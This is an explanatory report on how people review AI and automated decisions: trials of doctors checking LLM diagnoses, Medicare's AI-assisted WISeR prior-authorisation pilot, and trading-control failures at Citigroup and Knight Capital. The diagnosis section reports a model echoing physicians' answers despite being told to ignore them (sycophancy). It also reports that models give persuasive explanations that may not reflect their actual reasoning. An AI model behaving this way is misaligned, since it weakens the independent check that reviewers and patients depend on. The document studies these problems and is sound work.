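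Half the physicians also received a nudge, a design feature that steers people's attention but leaves them free to choose. When they opened the advice panel, they saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets at the top. Below that, each recommendation had a numerical rating and a coloured light. According to the trial's registration, reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. Red, in effect a mild soft stop, meant that average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy. Orange meant it was at least that high but below 100%, and green meant it was 100%.

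Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval excludes zero but includes effects too small to matter much.

The preprint's abstract doesn't show whether the nudge made physicians more discerning or just more suspicious, because it reports a single average, with no separate results for catching errors and accepting correct advice. Physicians who distrust all advice will do better on the flawed cases but may reject good advice on the sound ones. If the average covers all six cases, a gain of 7.6 points could mean a gain of about 15 on the flawed cases and no change on the sound ones, or a gain of 25 on the flawed cases and a loss of 10 on the sound ones. A hospital whose AI is usually right would benefit from the first result but could do worse overall with the second, because it would see far more sound advice than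 flawed.

The design also favours the traffic light in one respect. One of the three rating models was GPT-5.1, which was in effect checking ChatGPT's recommendations. It may catch errors that researchers insert by hand, but it is probably worse at catching the model's own consistent mistakes. If the other two models share such a mistake, the physician may see a green light for a wrong recommendation.

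### Who gives the first opinion

A hospital can instead change whether the doctor or the AI analyzes a case first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the doctor-first group, 43 physicians worked through each case with conventional resources, recorded their answers, and then pasted the case and their answers into the system. In both groups, the system could then show where its analysis and the doctor's agreed or differed, and critique each diagnosis.

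Physicians in the doctor-first group scored 75% on their initial, unaided answers and 82% on their final answers. The AI-first group scored 85%. The three-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. However, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

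The AI-first group was also slightly faster, taking about 10.5 minutes per case compared with 11.5 for the doctor-first group. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six doctor-first participants who had not followed the instructions, which widened it to 92 seconds.

These results seem to count against asking doctors to commit to an answer first, but they show little about what reviewers do when the advice is wrong, which is when review is needed. Nobody had planted errors in the model's advice, and the model alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, so physicians could raise their scores by agreeing with it more often.

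Some researchers would take the same numbers as an argument against human review. Medical Economics reports that an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together. An earlier trial with the same vignettes gives that view some support. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' scores, although the model alone did much better than they did. If reviewers reject more good advice than bad, review lowers accuracy. It may still be needed so that somebody with the authority to treat the patient takes responsibility for the decision, but in that case it should not be described as a safeguard against error.

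Having the doctor answer first has one advantage that the scores don't capture. Because the physicians recorded an initial answer, the researchers could see how the AI's advice changed it. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In those 12 cases, the physician gave up a better answer, usually losing one point out of four. When the AI goes first, there is no record of the doctor's initial answer, so an auditor can't tell whether the doctor agreed with the model or merely copied it.

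### When the model sides with the doctor

In the doctor-first group, the model was instructed to disregard the physician's answers and analyse the case independently, but the text it received included those answers, and they appeared to influence its output. After the trial, the researchers compared 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette. The model's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of doctor-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

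Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Training can encourage it, because people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer agreement. The comparison was small and unplanned, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance.

A second opinion is useful because it might differ from the first. Suppose an independent checker would object to 80% of a doctor's wrong diagnoses. If it instead adopts her view in half of all cases, whether she is right or wrong, it will object to only 40% of her wrong diagnoses. It will also agree with her more often, which she may take as confirmation.

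The doctor and the model should each reach a diagnosis before seeing the other's. A doctor who reads the model's diagnosis first may anchor on it, adjusting her thinking from that starting point instead of beginning afresh. A model that receives the doctor's diagnosis first may do much the same. The software could prevent both by storing the doctor's answer, sending the model only the case, and then showing the two conclusions side by side. Withholding the doctor's answer is much better than telling the model to ignore it.

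Even that would not make the two opinions fully independent in a clinic. In the trial, the physician and the model both worked from a text written by the researchers, but a doctor who writes her own summary decides which findings to include. If she has already settled on pneumonia, she may leave out the swollen leg that would have suggested a blood clot in the lung, and the model will probably give the same diagnosis.

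### Explanations that expose or hide an error

An explanation gives a reviewer more to check than a bare diagnosis does. In Everett and colleagues' trial, one physician objected to the model's claim that a patient had a fever because the case description included no fever. The recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual fever threshold of 100.4°F. The physician could catch the mistake because the claim was explicit and could be checked against the chart.

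*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help in general. The researchers asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

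| Format | Model correct | Radiologists' gain over control | Followed the model when it was wrong | Followed the model when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% | 81% to 90% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first item) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% | 75% to 88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% | 91% to 94% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

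Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, which Spitzer and colleagues attribute mainly to radiologists judging better whether the advice was right. The table only partly supports that explanation. Radiologists followed wrong advice far less often with step-by-step reasoning than with a ranked list, but about as often as with a bare answer. Compared with the bare answer, the reasoning seems to have helped mostly by making correct advice more persuasive. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step.

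The researchers tried to remove that last advantage. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning remained after they adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was not significant when they kept only the cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this also removed the cases where the format could matter most. The figures for wrong advice also rest on few cases, since a model that is right on 80% of 20 cases is wrong on only four.

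The ranked list did worst at exposing errors, which is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid fixing on one diagnosis too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. That can't be the full explanation, because in three of the 20 cases the correct diagnosis was on the list but not at the top, and radiologists still tended to choose the first item.

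A chain of reasons helps most when it contains a claim that the reader can check against something else, as with the fever. It helps less when the model gives a wrong diagnosis and a coherent explanation for it. In the radiology experiment, step-by-step reasoning never combined a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation, because the explanation was written to support the diagnosis. A reviewer who checks only whether the steps fit together will miss this kind of error. The stated reasons also may not be the ones that led the model to its answer.

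Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the step-by-step explanation was wrong (94%) as when it was right (91%). They may have recognised the diagnosis on the scan and paid little attention to the explanation. The patient still gets the right diagnosis in these cases, but a doctor's approval of a recommendation doesn't show that she has checked the reasoning.

Persuasive explanations are most likely to mislead readers who can't check the claims. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions that gave plain-language explanations. A persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to trust the tool whether it was right or wrong. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training. A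 hospital that assigns staff to review advice outside their specialty should expect explanations to mislead them more often.

### From vignettes to clinics

These experiments show that trained doctors can miss errors they should be able to catch, but not how often this happens in practice. Some differences between a vignette and a clinic would make doctors miss more errors in the clinic, and others would make them miss fewer.

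In both of Qazi's trials, half of the advice in the flawed sets was wrong, so volunteers who noticed one error had good reason to look for others. A doctor whose AI tool has been right for the past hundred patients has much less reason to look, so doctors in practice may catch a smaller share of errors than the volunteers did. The volunteers also had about 12 minutes per case and no patients waiting.

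On the other hand, a doctor in a clinic can question the patient again, repeat an examination or order another test, any of which may expose a wrong diagnosis. She also has more to lose from a mistake than a volunteer in a trial. Models newer than those in the trials should make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) gave physicians AI suggestions while they questioned a simulated patient, which is closer to practice than a written case. It also found signs of overreliance, so the problem probably isn't limited to written cases.

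*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that looked for traces of the chatbot's influence in physicians' notes. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that physicians were not simply adopting its output. The result could equally mean that physicians paid the chatbot little attention, or that they would have reached the same conclusions without it. It also doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong recommendation.

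A hospital could test how well doctors review AI advice by planting errors in training cases that look like ordinary work, since planting them in advice about real patients would be unethical. Alternatively, it could record each doctor's initial view and the AI's recommendation, then compare both with the correct diagnosis once it is known.

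## Medicare's rule that a clinician must approve every AI-assisted denial

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. Original Medicare, the US government's own insurance for people who are 65 or older or have a disability, has rarely required it. Doctors usually treat the patient first and then send a claim to a regional contractor, a private insurer that processes Medicare's payments. Reviewers examine fewer than 1% of claims by hand.

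In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a technology company uses AI and clinicians to review requests for 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Emergency care is exempt.

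WISeR has two reviews, one inside the other. The company reviews the doctor's request, usually before the patient is treated. If its software recommends a refusal, a licensed clinician has to review the case before the company can issue one, but approvals don't need a clinician.

### The path of a request

Suppose a doctor in Washington state wants to give a patient a steroid injection for back pain. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor sends the request and the patient's records to Virtix Health, the company assigned to Washington, either directly or through the regional contractor. Virtix checks that the patient has Original Medicare and that the billing details are valid. If either check fails, it dismisses the request without considering whether the patient needs the injection.

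If the paperwork is in order, Virtix compares the records with Medicare's published coverage criteria, which is a contradiction check on the doctor's recommendation. If the records meet the criteria, Virtix issues an approval valid for 120 days, and the regional contractor will normally pay the claim. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the aim is automatic approval "wherever possible".

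When the software finds that the records do not meet the criteria, a clinician must review the request and agree before Virtix refuses it. The refusal letter has to explain the reason in detail. It also includes a tracking number, which the doctor needs for billing. Virtix should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.

The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician with expertise in the condition. She can also give the injection anyway, submit a claim that the regional contractor will deny, and appeal the denial. A formal appeal is therefore possible only after treatment, when the doctor or the patient has already risked having to pay for it.

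She can also skip prior authorisation. Virtix then reviews the claim after the treatment but before Medicare pays, and she has 45 days to supply the records it asks for.

### The clinician's qualifications and time

CMS requires a clinician "with relevant clinical expertise" to review every refusal, and its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* adds that the reviewer must be "appropriately licensed". Neither phrase requires the reviewer to be a doctor. The exact definition is in CMS's agreements with the companies. Virtix Health goes further and promises on its *WISeR Model* page that a board-certified, licensed physician reviews each refusal.

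In a letter published by the Office of Representative DelBene (2026), 31 members of Congress asked CMS how many of the discussions doctors requested about a refusal involved a reviewer from the doctor's own or a similar specialty, and how many involved someone who was not a physician.

A clinician's licence gives her the authority to make the decision but is no evidence that she has considered the case. In trials, doctors often accepted wrong advice from language models. The guide sets deadlines for answering requests but no minimum time for a clinician's review. The available figures on speed measure how long doctors wait for an answer. That wait may include days in a queue and only seconds of a clinician's attention.

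The rate at which clinicians disagree with the software would be more informative. The closest available figures come from Texas, where the company approved about 62% of requests initially and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (Medicare Policy Initiative, 2026) cites these figures from *The Washington Post*. They imply that physicians approved about 58% of the requests that were not initially approved (22 of every 38).

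The summary does not make clear whether those physicians were carrying out the mandatory review or reviewing requests that doctors had resubmitted after a refusal. If it was the mandatory review, the physicians were not simply accepting the software's recommendations, but the software was recommending refusal for many requests that deserved approval. If the requests had been resubmitted, the figures show how often the company corrected refusals it had already issued. The figures also cover only a short period in one state, and they don't show how many of the remaining refusals were right.

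### Where the authority went

Before the pilot, the regional contractor decided whether Medicare would pay. It still issues the formal approval or denial but must follow the technology company's conclusion. CGS Medicare's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*, written for providers in Ohio, lists issuing "affirmation or denial decisions" among the tasks of Innovaccer, the company for that state.

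The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined this arrangement in May 2026. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026) concludes that the notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over these claims from the regional contractors to the companies. The contractors therefore can't stop a refusal they consider wrong, so their step provides no second review.

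Four senators had asked GAO whether the notice was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The health department, which includes CMS, replied that the notice was only guidance. It also argued that its voluntary models do not affect anyone's rights unless that person chooses to take part, and that coverage requirements had not changed.

GAO rejected these arguments. Companies volunteer for the pilot, but doctors in the six states cannot avoid its reviews if they want Medicare to pay for the selected services. The coverage criteria are the same, but a new decision-maker with new technology and a different financial incentive might apply them differently. GAO cited a 1982 case in which home health agencies had lost the option of sending their claims directly to the government. A federal appeals court found that this change of decision-maker had substantially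 affected the agencies' rights.

GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice. It described the pilot's eventual effect on coverage as unclear, and it did not find that the companies had wrongly refused requests or that they lacked the legal power to decide them. CMS had waived provisions that might have restricted who could perform prior authorisation, using its authority to test new payment models.

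### Payment for refusals

CMS pays the regional contractors for what their reviews cost. It pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending that their refusals avert. For each refusal that qualifies, the payment is:

average Medicare cost × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The average cost is for the same state and covers the service and most of what doctors bill with it. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It is applied so that companies aren't paid for savings that would have happened anyway. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%.

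Suppose the injection costs Medicare $1,000 on average and the discount is 10%. A refusal then earns the company $225 with the highest quality score and $202.50 with the lowest. An approval earns it nothing, and the company pays for the review either way.

CMS argues that the payment rules discourage wrongful refusals. The company loses the $225 if it later approves a resubmitted request within 120 days, or if someone wins an appeal after the regional contractor denies the claim. If CMS has already paid, it takes the money back. The company must process every resubmission at its own expense, and it earns at most one payment for each patient and service. CMS can audit the company's decisions, withhold its payments or remove it from the pilot.

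But these rules leave gaps. A low quality score reduces a company's payment by at most 10%, so a company with the lowest score could recover the lost income by refusing about 11% more requests. An appeal is also possible only after someone provides the treatment and submits a claim. If a patient gives up after a refusal, there is no claim to appeal, and the company keeps its payment. CMS counts the cost of the injection as averted spending whether or not the patient needed it.

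The American Medical Association warned CMS in 2025 that paying companies in this way could lead them to refuse necessary care. This is a risk, not evidence that any clinician has changed a decision for money. The guide covers what CMS pays the companies but not how the companies pay their clinicians, who may have no personal stake in a refusal.

### Delays and missing letters

Most of the detailed evidence on delay comes from a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed against CMS in March 2026 to obtain records about the pilot. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March.

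| State and company | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on February 6, some as old as 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and had resolved most of the causes |
| Arizona, Zyter | No determination letters sent to doctors or patients, according to CMS's letter of February 27 | Joined about a month late, had technical problems that did not affect clinical review, and met deadlines as of February 28 |
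| Washington, Virtix | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply among the released records |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | Online portal still not working by an extended deadline of February 5 | No written reply among the released records |

The New Jersey figure shows a backlog but not how common delays were. CMS's letter, as Hanson quotes it, omits the total number of requests and how many of the 459 had passed the three-day limit.

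The missing letters in Arizona may have caused delays even if, as Zyter maintains, its clinicians were working normally. A doctor who receives no letter doesn't know whether Medicare will pay. Blank letters, like those in Washington, also fail the traceability check, because the doctor can't tell which criterion the patient failed to meet or what evidence to send next.

CMS told members of Congress that early reports showed companies reaching decisions within one to three days. The members replied that this seemed to leave out the time between the company's decision and the doctor receiving the tracking number needed to submit a claim. The regional contractor can take 24 to 36 hours to create that number. According to EFF, CMS's internal status reports also show that companies missed the 72-hour limit for a significant number of requests, and that one request went unanswered for 83 days.

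The best-known evidence of longer waits for treatment is an April 2026 survey of 16 Washington hospitals by the state's hospital association. In *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, Washington's Senator Cantwell reports that procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight. Her text describes this as the time to receive approval, but the accompanying table describes it as the time to complete the procedure, and the report does not resolve the discrepancy.

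The survey has other limits. Cantwell opposes the pilot, and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses to pay for a procedure. Her report does not say how the association chose the 16 hospitals or how they measured waiting times. Separate figures from the University of Washington's medical system show an average response time of 15 to 20 days and almost 100 patients waiting for spinal injections. Those figures cover only one hospital system but are broadly consistent with CMS's own records.

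Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old in Washington with severe back pain, was refused treatment on March 4 and approved on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request, according to Cantwell. He couldn't drive or leave the house while he waited. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that Bill Curry, a rancher in Oklahoma, learned only on arriving at his clinic that his usual injection now needed approval. He had to come back about a month later and spent a total of ten hours on the road.

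### What the refusals show

Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Neither fact shows how often the refusals were wrong, because refusing most requests would be correct if most failed to meet Medicare's criteria.

CMS has reason to expect many poor requests, because it chose services with a history of fraud or overuse, and the doctors who provide them earn more when they perform more procedures. An unnecessary nerve stimulator exposes the patient to pain, bleeding and infection. CMS argues that WISeR only enforces existing coverage criteria, and that doctors who obtain approval know in advance that Medicare will pay.

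CMS also plans to exempt doctors whose requests are usually approved. To qualify, a doctor must submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have at least 90% of them approved, though companies may set a lower approval threshold. The exemption would spare reliable doctors the delay and focus reviews on doctors who more often submit poor requests, so a larger share of refusals should be correct. These benefits depend on the companies judging requests accurately, because a doctor with too many wrongful refusals will not qualify.

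Wrongful approvals matter too. Shortly before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. While this lasted, it protected patients in Ohio from wrongful refusals but not from unnecessary procedures.

An audit could measure both kinds of error by having independent clinicians judge a random sample of approved and refused requests without knowing the outcome. CMS says it audits the companies' decisions and factors the results into its quality scores. In June 2026, Representative DelBene's office and the other signatories asked when the first audit would be public, what share of refusals doctors appealed, and what share were overturned.

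Even those figures would need careful reading. The same letter cites a 2018 government report that 75% of appealed refusals were overturned in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Original Medicare. Doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate among all refusals may be much lower. But a patient who doesn't appeal may still have needed the treatment.

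### Private insurers and state laws

Similar disputes about private insurers began before WISeR. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, the estates of deceased patients allege that UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to end the patients' coverage for nursing care too early. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used the tool to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege an error rate above 90%, but they derive it from successful appeals, so the figure has the weakness just described. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of the claims but let others proceed, including one for breach of contract, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

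The dispute over Cigna's PXDX system is about whether doctors properly reviewed the claims they denied. The software compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it, and sends mismatches to a doctor. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this, saying that the software was not AI and was used to review claims only after treatment. If ProPublica's figure is right, licensed doctors formally made those decisions but could not have read the patients' records.

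Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* places the pilot alongside efforts by US states to regulate how insurers use AI. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved may deny care as medically unnecessary. The law applies to health plans and insurers that the state regulates, not to Original Medicare. Like WISeR's rule, it specifies who must decide but sets no minimum time for reading the file.

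### Legal and funding status

GAO's finding gave opponents in Congress a faster route to a vote on repeal, but it did not stop the pilot. In July 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal resolution. A month earlier, the House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR, but it stalled.

The pilot was still running in November 2026 under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11. Hanson reports that opponents could try to halt it through the next spending bill, before a new Congress with Democrats in control of both chambers takes office on January 3, 2027.

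## Citigroup's mistaken share order of 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London investment firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. An execution algorithm, which splits large orders into small ones and sends them to exchanges, then acted on the order. The case is relevant to AI because a check on an order's size works the same way whether a person or a program proposed the order.

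Two UK regulators investigated the incident. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. Each published its findings in a *Final Notice* (2024).

### From entry to cancellation

That morning, a UK bank holiday, Citigroup received a request to sell futures on a global share index. The trader wanted to offset part of the risk by selling a basket of European shares. A tool traders used to build such baskets was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader typed the order directly into the order-entry system, PTE. The form had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million, the intended dollar value, into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so PTE created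 349 stock orders worth more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader checked the size but looked at only one field, which multiplied the number of units by the index price. The data feed for that price was down, so PTE used −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and continued. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

At 08:56, PTE displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up, with only 18 visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of the warnings were hard blocks, the regulators' term for hard stops, and the rest were soft blocks. The pop-up offered a choice between "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader overrode the soft blocks without scrolling down, and the hard blocks removed 58 of the stock orders. A final box showed that the remaining 291 orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

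The algorithm started selling at 08:56:40. It had divided each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, so only a fraction reached the exchanges at first. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk system to check that a colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The trader expected it to show that Citigroup had a $1.075 billion position that would gain from rising prices, but it showed an $800 million bet on falling prices, which was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it.

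By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries. This was 0.3% of the mistaken basket but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The regulators say that the sales coincided with the fall, but do not say how much of it the sales caused. Citigroup lost $48 million.

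### Reconciling the amounts

The notices give several figures for the value that Citigroup's controls stopped, because the figures were measured at different stages. The FCA's breakdown shows how they are related.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed to the electronic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
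| Refused by that system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Not suspended before the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The FCA also says that controls kept $255 billion from reaching the algorithm. This is the $248 billion plus the value of the seven orders that the trading system rejected because data was missing or markets were closed for the holiday, not because of their size. There were probably more hard-block warnings (65) than stopped orders (58) because some orders broke both of PTE's hard limits, on value and on number of shares.

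Subtracting $163 billion from $189 billion leaves $26 billion, not $24.6 billion. The FCA does not explain the difference, which is too large to come from rounding alone.

### Missing and badly set limits

Four simple comparisons could have stopped the order or reduced the damage. Within two weeks, Citigroup changed the limits for three of them and tightened a control related to the fourth.

| Comparison | On 2 May 2022 | After the changes |
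|---|---|---|
| Total value of the basket | Soft block at $100 million, no hard block | Hard block at $4 billion |
| Value of each stock order | Soft block at $50 million, hard block at $2 billion | Hard block at $250 million |
| Order size against average daily volume | Soft block at 30%, no hard block for orders sent to the algorithm | Hard block at 95% |
| Price movement during selling | No hard price-tolerance block in PTE; trading system suspended a stock after a 15% move | Suspension after a 5% move |

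The FCA considers a hard limit on total value the primary protection against this kind of mistake. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The mistaken basket was 111 times that limit, so the same control in London would have cancelled all 349 orders. The intended basket was less than 1.5% of the limit and would have passed.

A $4 billion hard limit would catch this mistake for almost any basket. Typing dollars into the units field multiplied the order by about 7,684, so any intended basket above roughly $520,000 would have exceeded the limit. Smaller errors could still get through. One extra zero would turn $58 million into $580 million, which exceeds the soft limit but not the hard one. Two extra zeros would make it $5.8 billion, which the hard limit would block.

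The London desk's soft block on total value did trigger, but because of the missing data feed, its warning showed only that PTE could not find the total. The warning was at the bottom of the list of 711. The final confirmation box did show a total for the remaining orders, so PTE could evidently add them up. If a program can't calculate the number it needs to compare with a hard limit, it should stop the order until someone supplies that number.

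The $2 billion limit on each stock order was far too high to do the same job. Orders in the mistaken basket averaged $1.27 billion, compared with about $166,000 in the intended basket, so most of them passed. The 291 orders that passed were worth $196 billion in total. Under the later limit of $250 million, they could have been worth at most $73 billion. That lower limit could still have let through a basket hundreds of times too large, so a limit on the total would also have been needed.

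Average daily volume is the number of a company's shares that normally change hands in a day. Comparing an order with this figure accounts for differences between companies, since a sale that is routine for a large company may overwhelm the market for a small one. In London, Citigroup already had a hard block at 95% of average daily volume, but only for orders that bypassed the algorithm. According to the FCA, applying the block to the algorithm's orders as well would have stopped every order in the basket.

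A price-tolerance limit prevents trades at prices too far from the intended one. It can stop the selling once prices fall sharply, though it can't detect that an order is the wrong size. The PRA criticised Citigroup for having no such hard block in PTE for these orders. The trading system did suspend sales of a stock whose price had moved by 15% since the order arrived, but this stopped only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and hadn't reviewed it in the following two years. The PRA says a 5% threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

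### Why the warnings and alerts failed

The trader could dismiss all 646 soft warnings with one click. Like the hospital prescribers who override most drug warnings, traders had become used to such messages. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a PTE pop-up that turned out to indicate a real problem. The trader told Citigroup that the pop-up appeared often because of data and price-limit issues. Three months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that managers in the region's share-trading business did not monitor whether traders had good reasons for overriding PTE's soft blocks.

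ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, recommends making such warnings harder to dismiss. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) suggests requiring traders to do something active, such as re-entering the order's details. This might have drawn the Citigroup trader's attention to the wrong field, although someone who is sure that an order is correct may repeat the mistake.

Within six seconds of receiving the orders, the trading system generated 284 more alerts, one for each order, all for values above $25 million. The alerts did not stop the orders. The team that normally watched for such alerts was on leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that mainly monitored clients' orders. That team was understaffed, and Citigroup had been trying to fill a vacancy on it for a year.

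The covering desk did not pass on the alerts, though the monitoring screen showed that the orders all came from one desk and one trader. As prices fell, the covering desk was answering clients' questions about the market, phoning other Citigroup traders and checking newswires for an explanation. It learned from a senior manager that Citigroup was involved, but only after the trader had cancelled the order.

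A separate risk team was supposed to provide a second line of monitoring, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, hiding most of the order's value from the team. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

Prompt monitoring could only have limited the damage, because the selling had already begun. Citigroup sold an average of about $100 million of shares a minute, so if the covering desk had got the order cancelled within three minutes, sales might have been about $300 million. A hard block on total value would have prevented all the sales.

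In May 2024, the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, after discounts of 30% for settling. The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error* puts the total at £61.6 million. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. The UK rules require firms to set appropriate trading limits, prevent erroneous orders, carry out real-time monitoring and have a way to cancel all outstanding orders immediately.

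### Knight Capital and the unconnected limit

Citigroup checked orders before they reached the market but lacked some of the necessary limits. Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had a relevant limit in 2012 but had not connected it to the software that sent its orders.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a software update. A technician left the new code off one of eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone else to check the work. When the market opened on 1 August, obsolete code on that server kept sending orders for customers whose requests Knight had already filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million.

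Many of the trades went into an account with a $2 million position limit. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them, together more than 3,000 times that limit. The orders continued because no software stopped new orders when the account exceeded its limit.

Knight's main risk tool, PMON, showed positions only after trades were made. It did not send automatic alerts or display the limits, and it ran late when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading began, but Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

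Comparing the orders entering and leaving the router could have exposed the fault. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, it should not send another order. The SEC (2013) lists the lack of this comparison among the failures for which Knight paid a $12 million penalty. It also found that Knight's reviews had mostly checked whether existing controls worked as designed, not what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The PRA made a similar criticism of Citigroup, which tested each trading system separately but not the path of an order through all of them.

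### What US brokers must check before sending an order

Knight's penalty was the first under the US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010. The rule covers brokers that trade for themselves as well as those that trade for customers. Before an order leaves the firm, the broker's controls must be reasonably designed to:

- block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole
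- block erroneous orders, including duplicates and those outside appropriate limits on price or size
- block orders that break any regulation the broker must satisfy before entering them
- restrict the trading system to people and accounts that the broker has approved.

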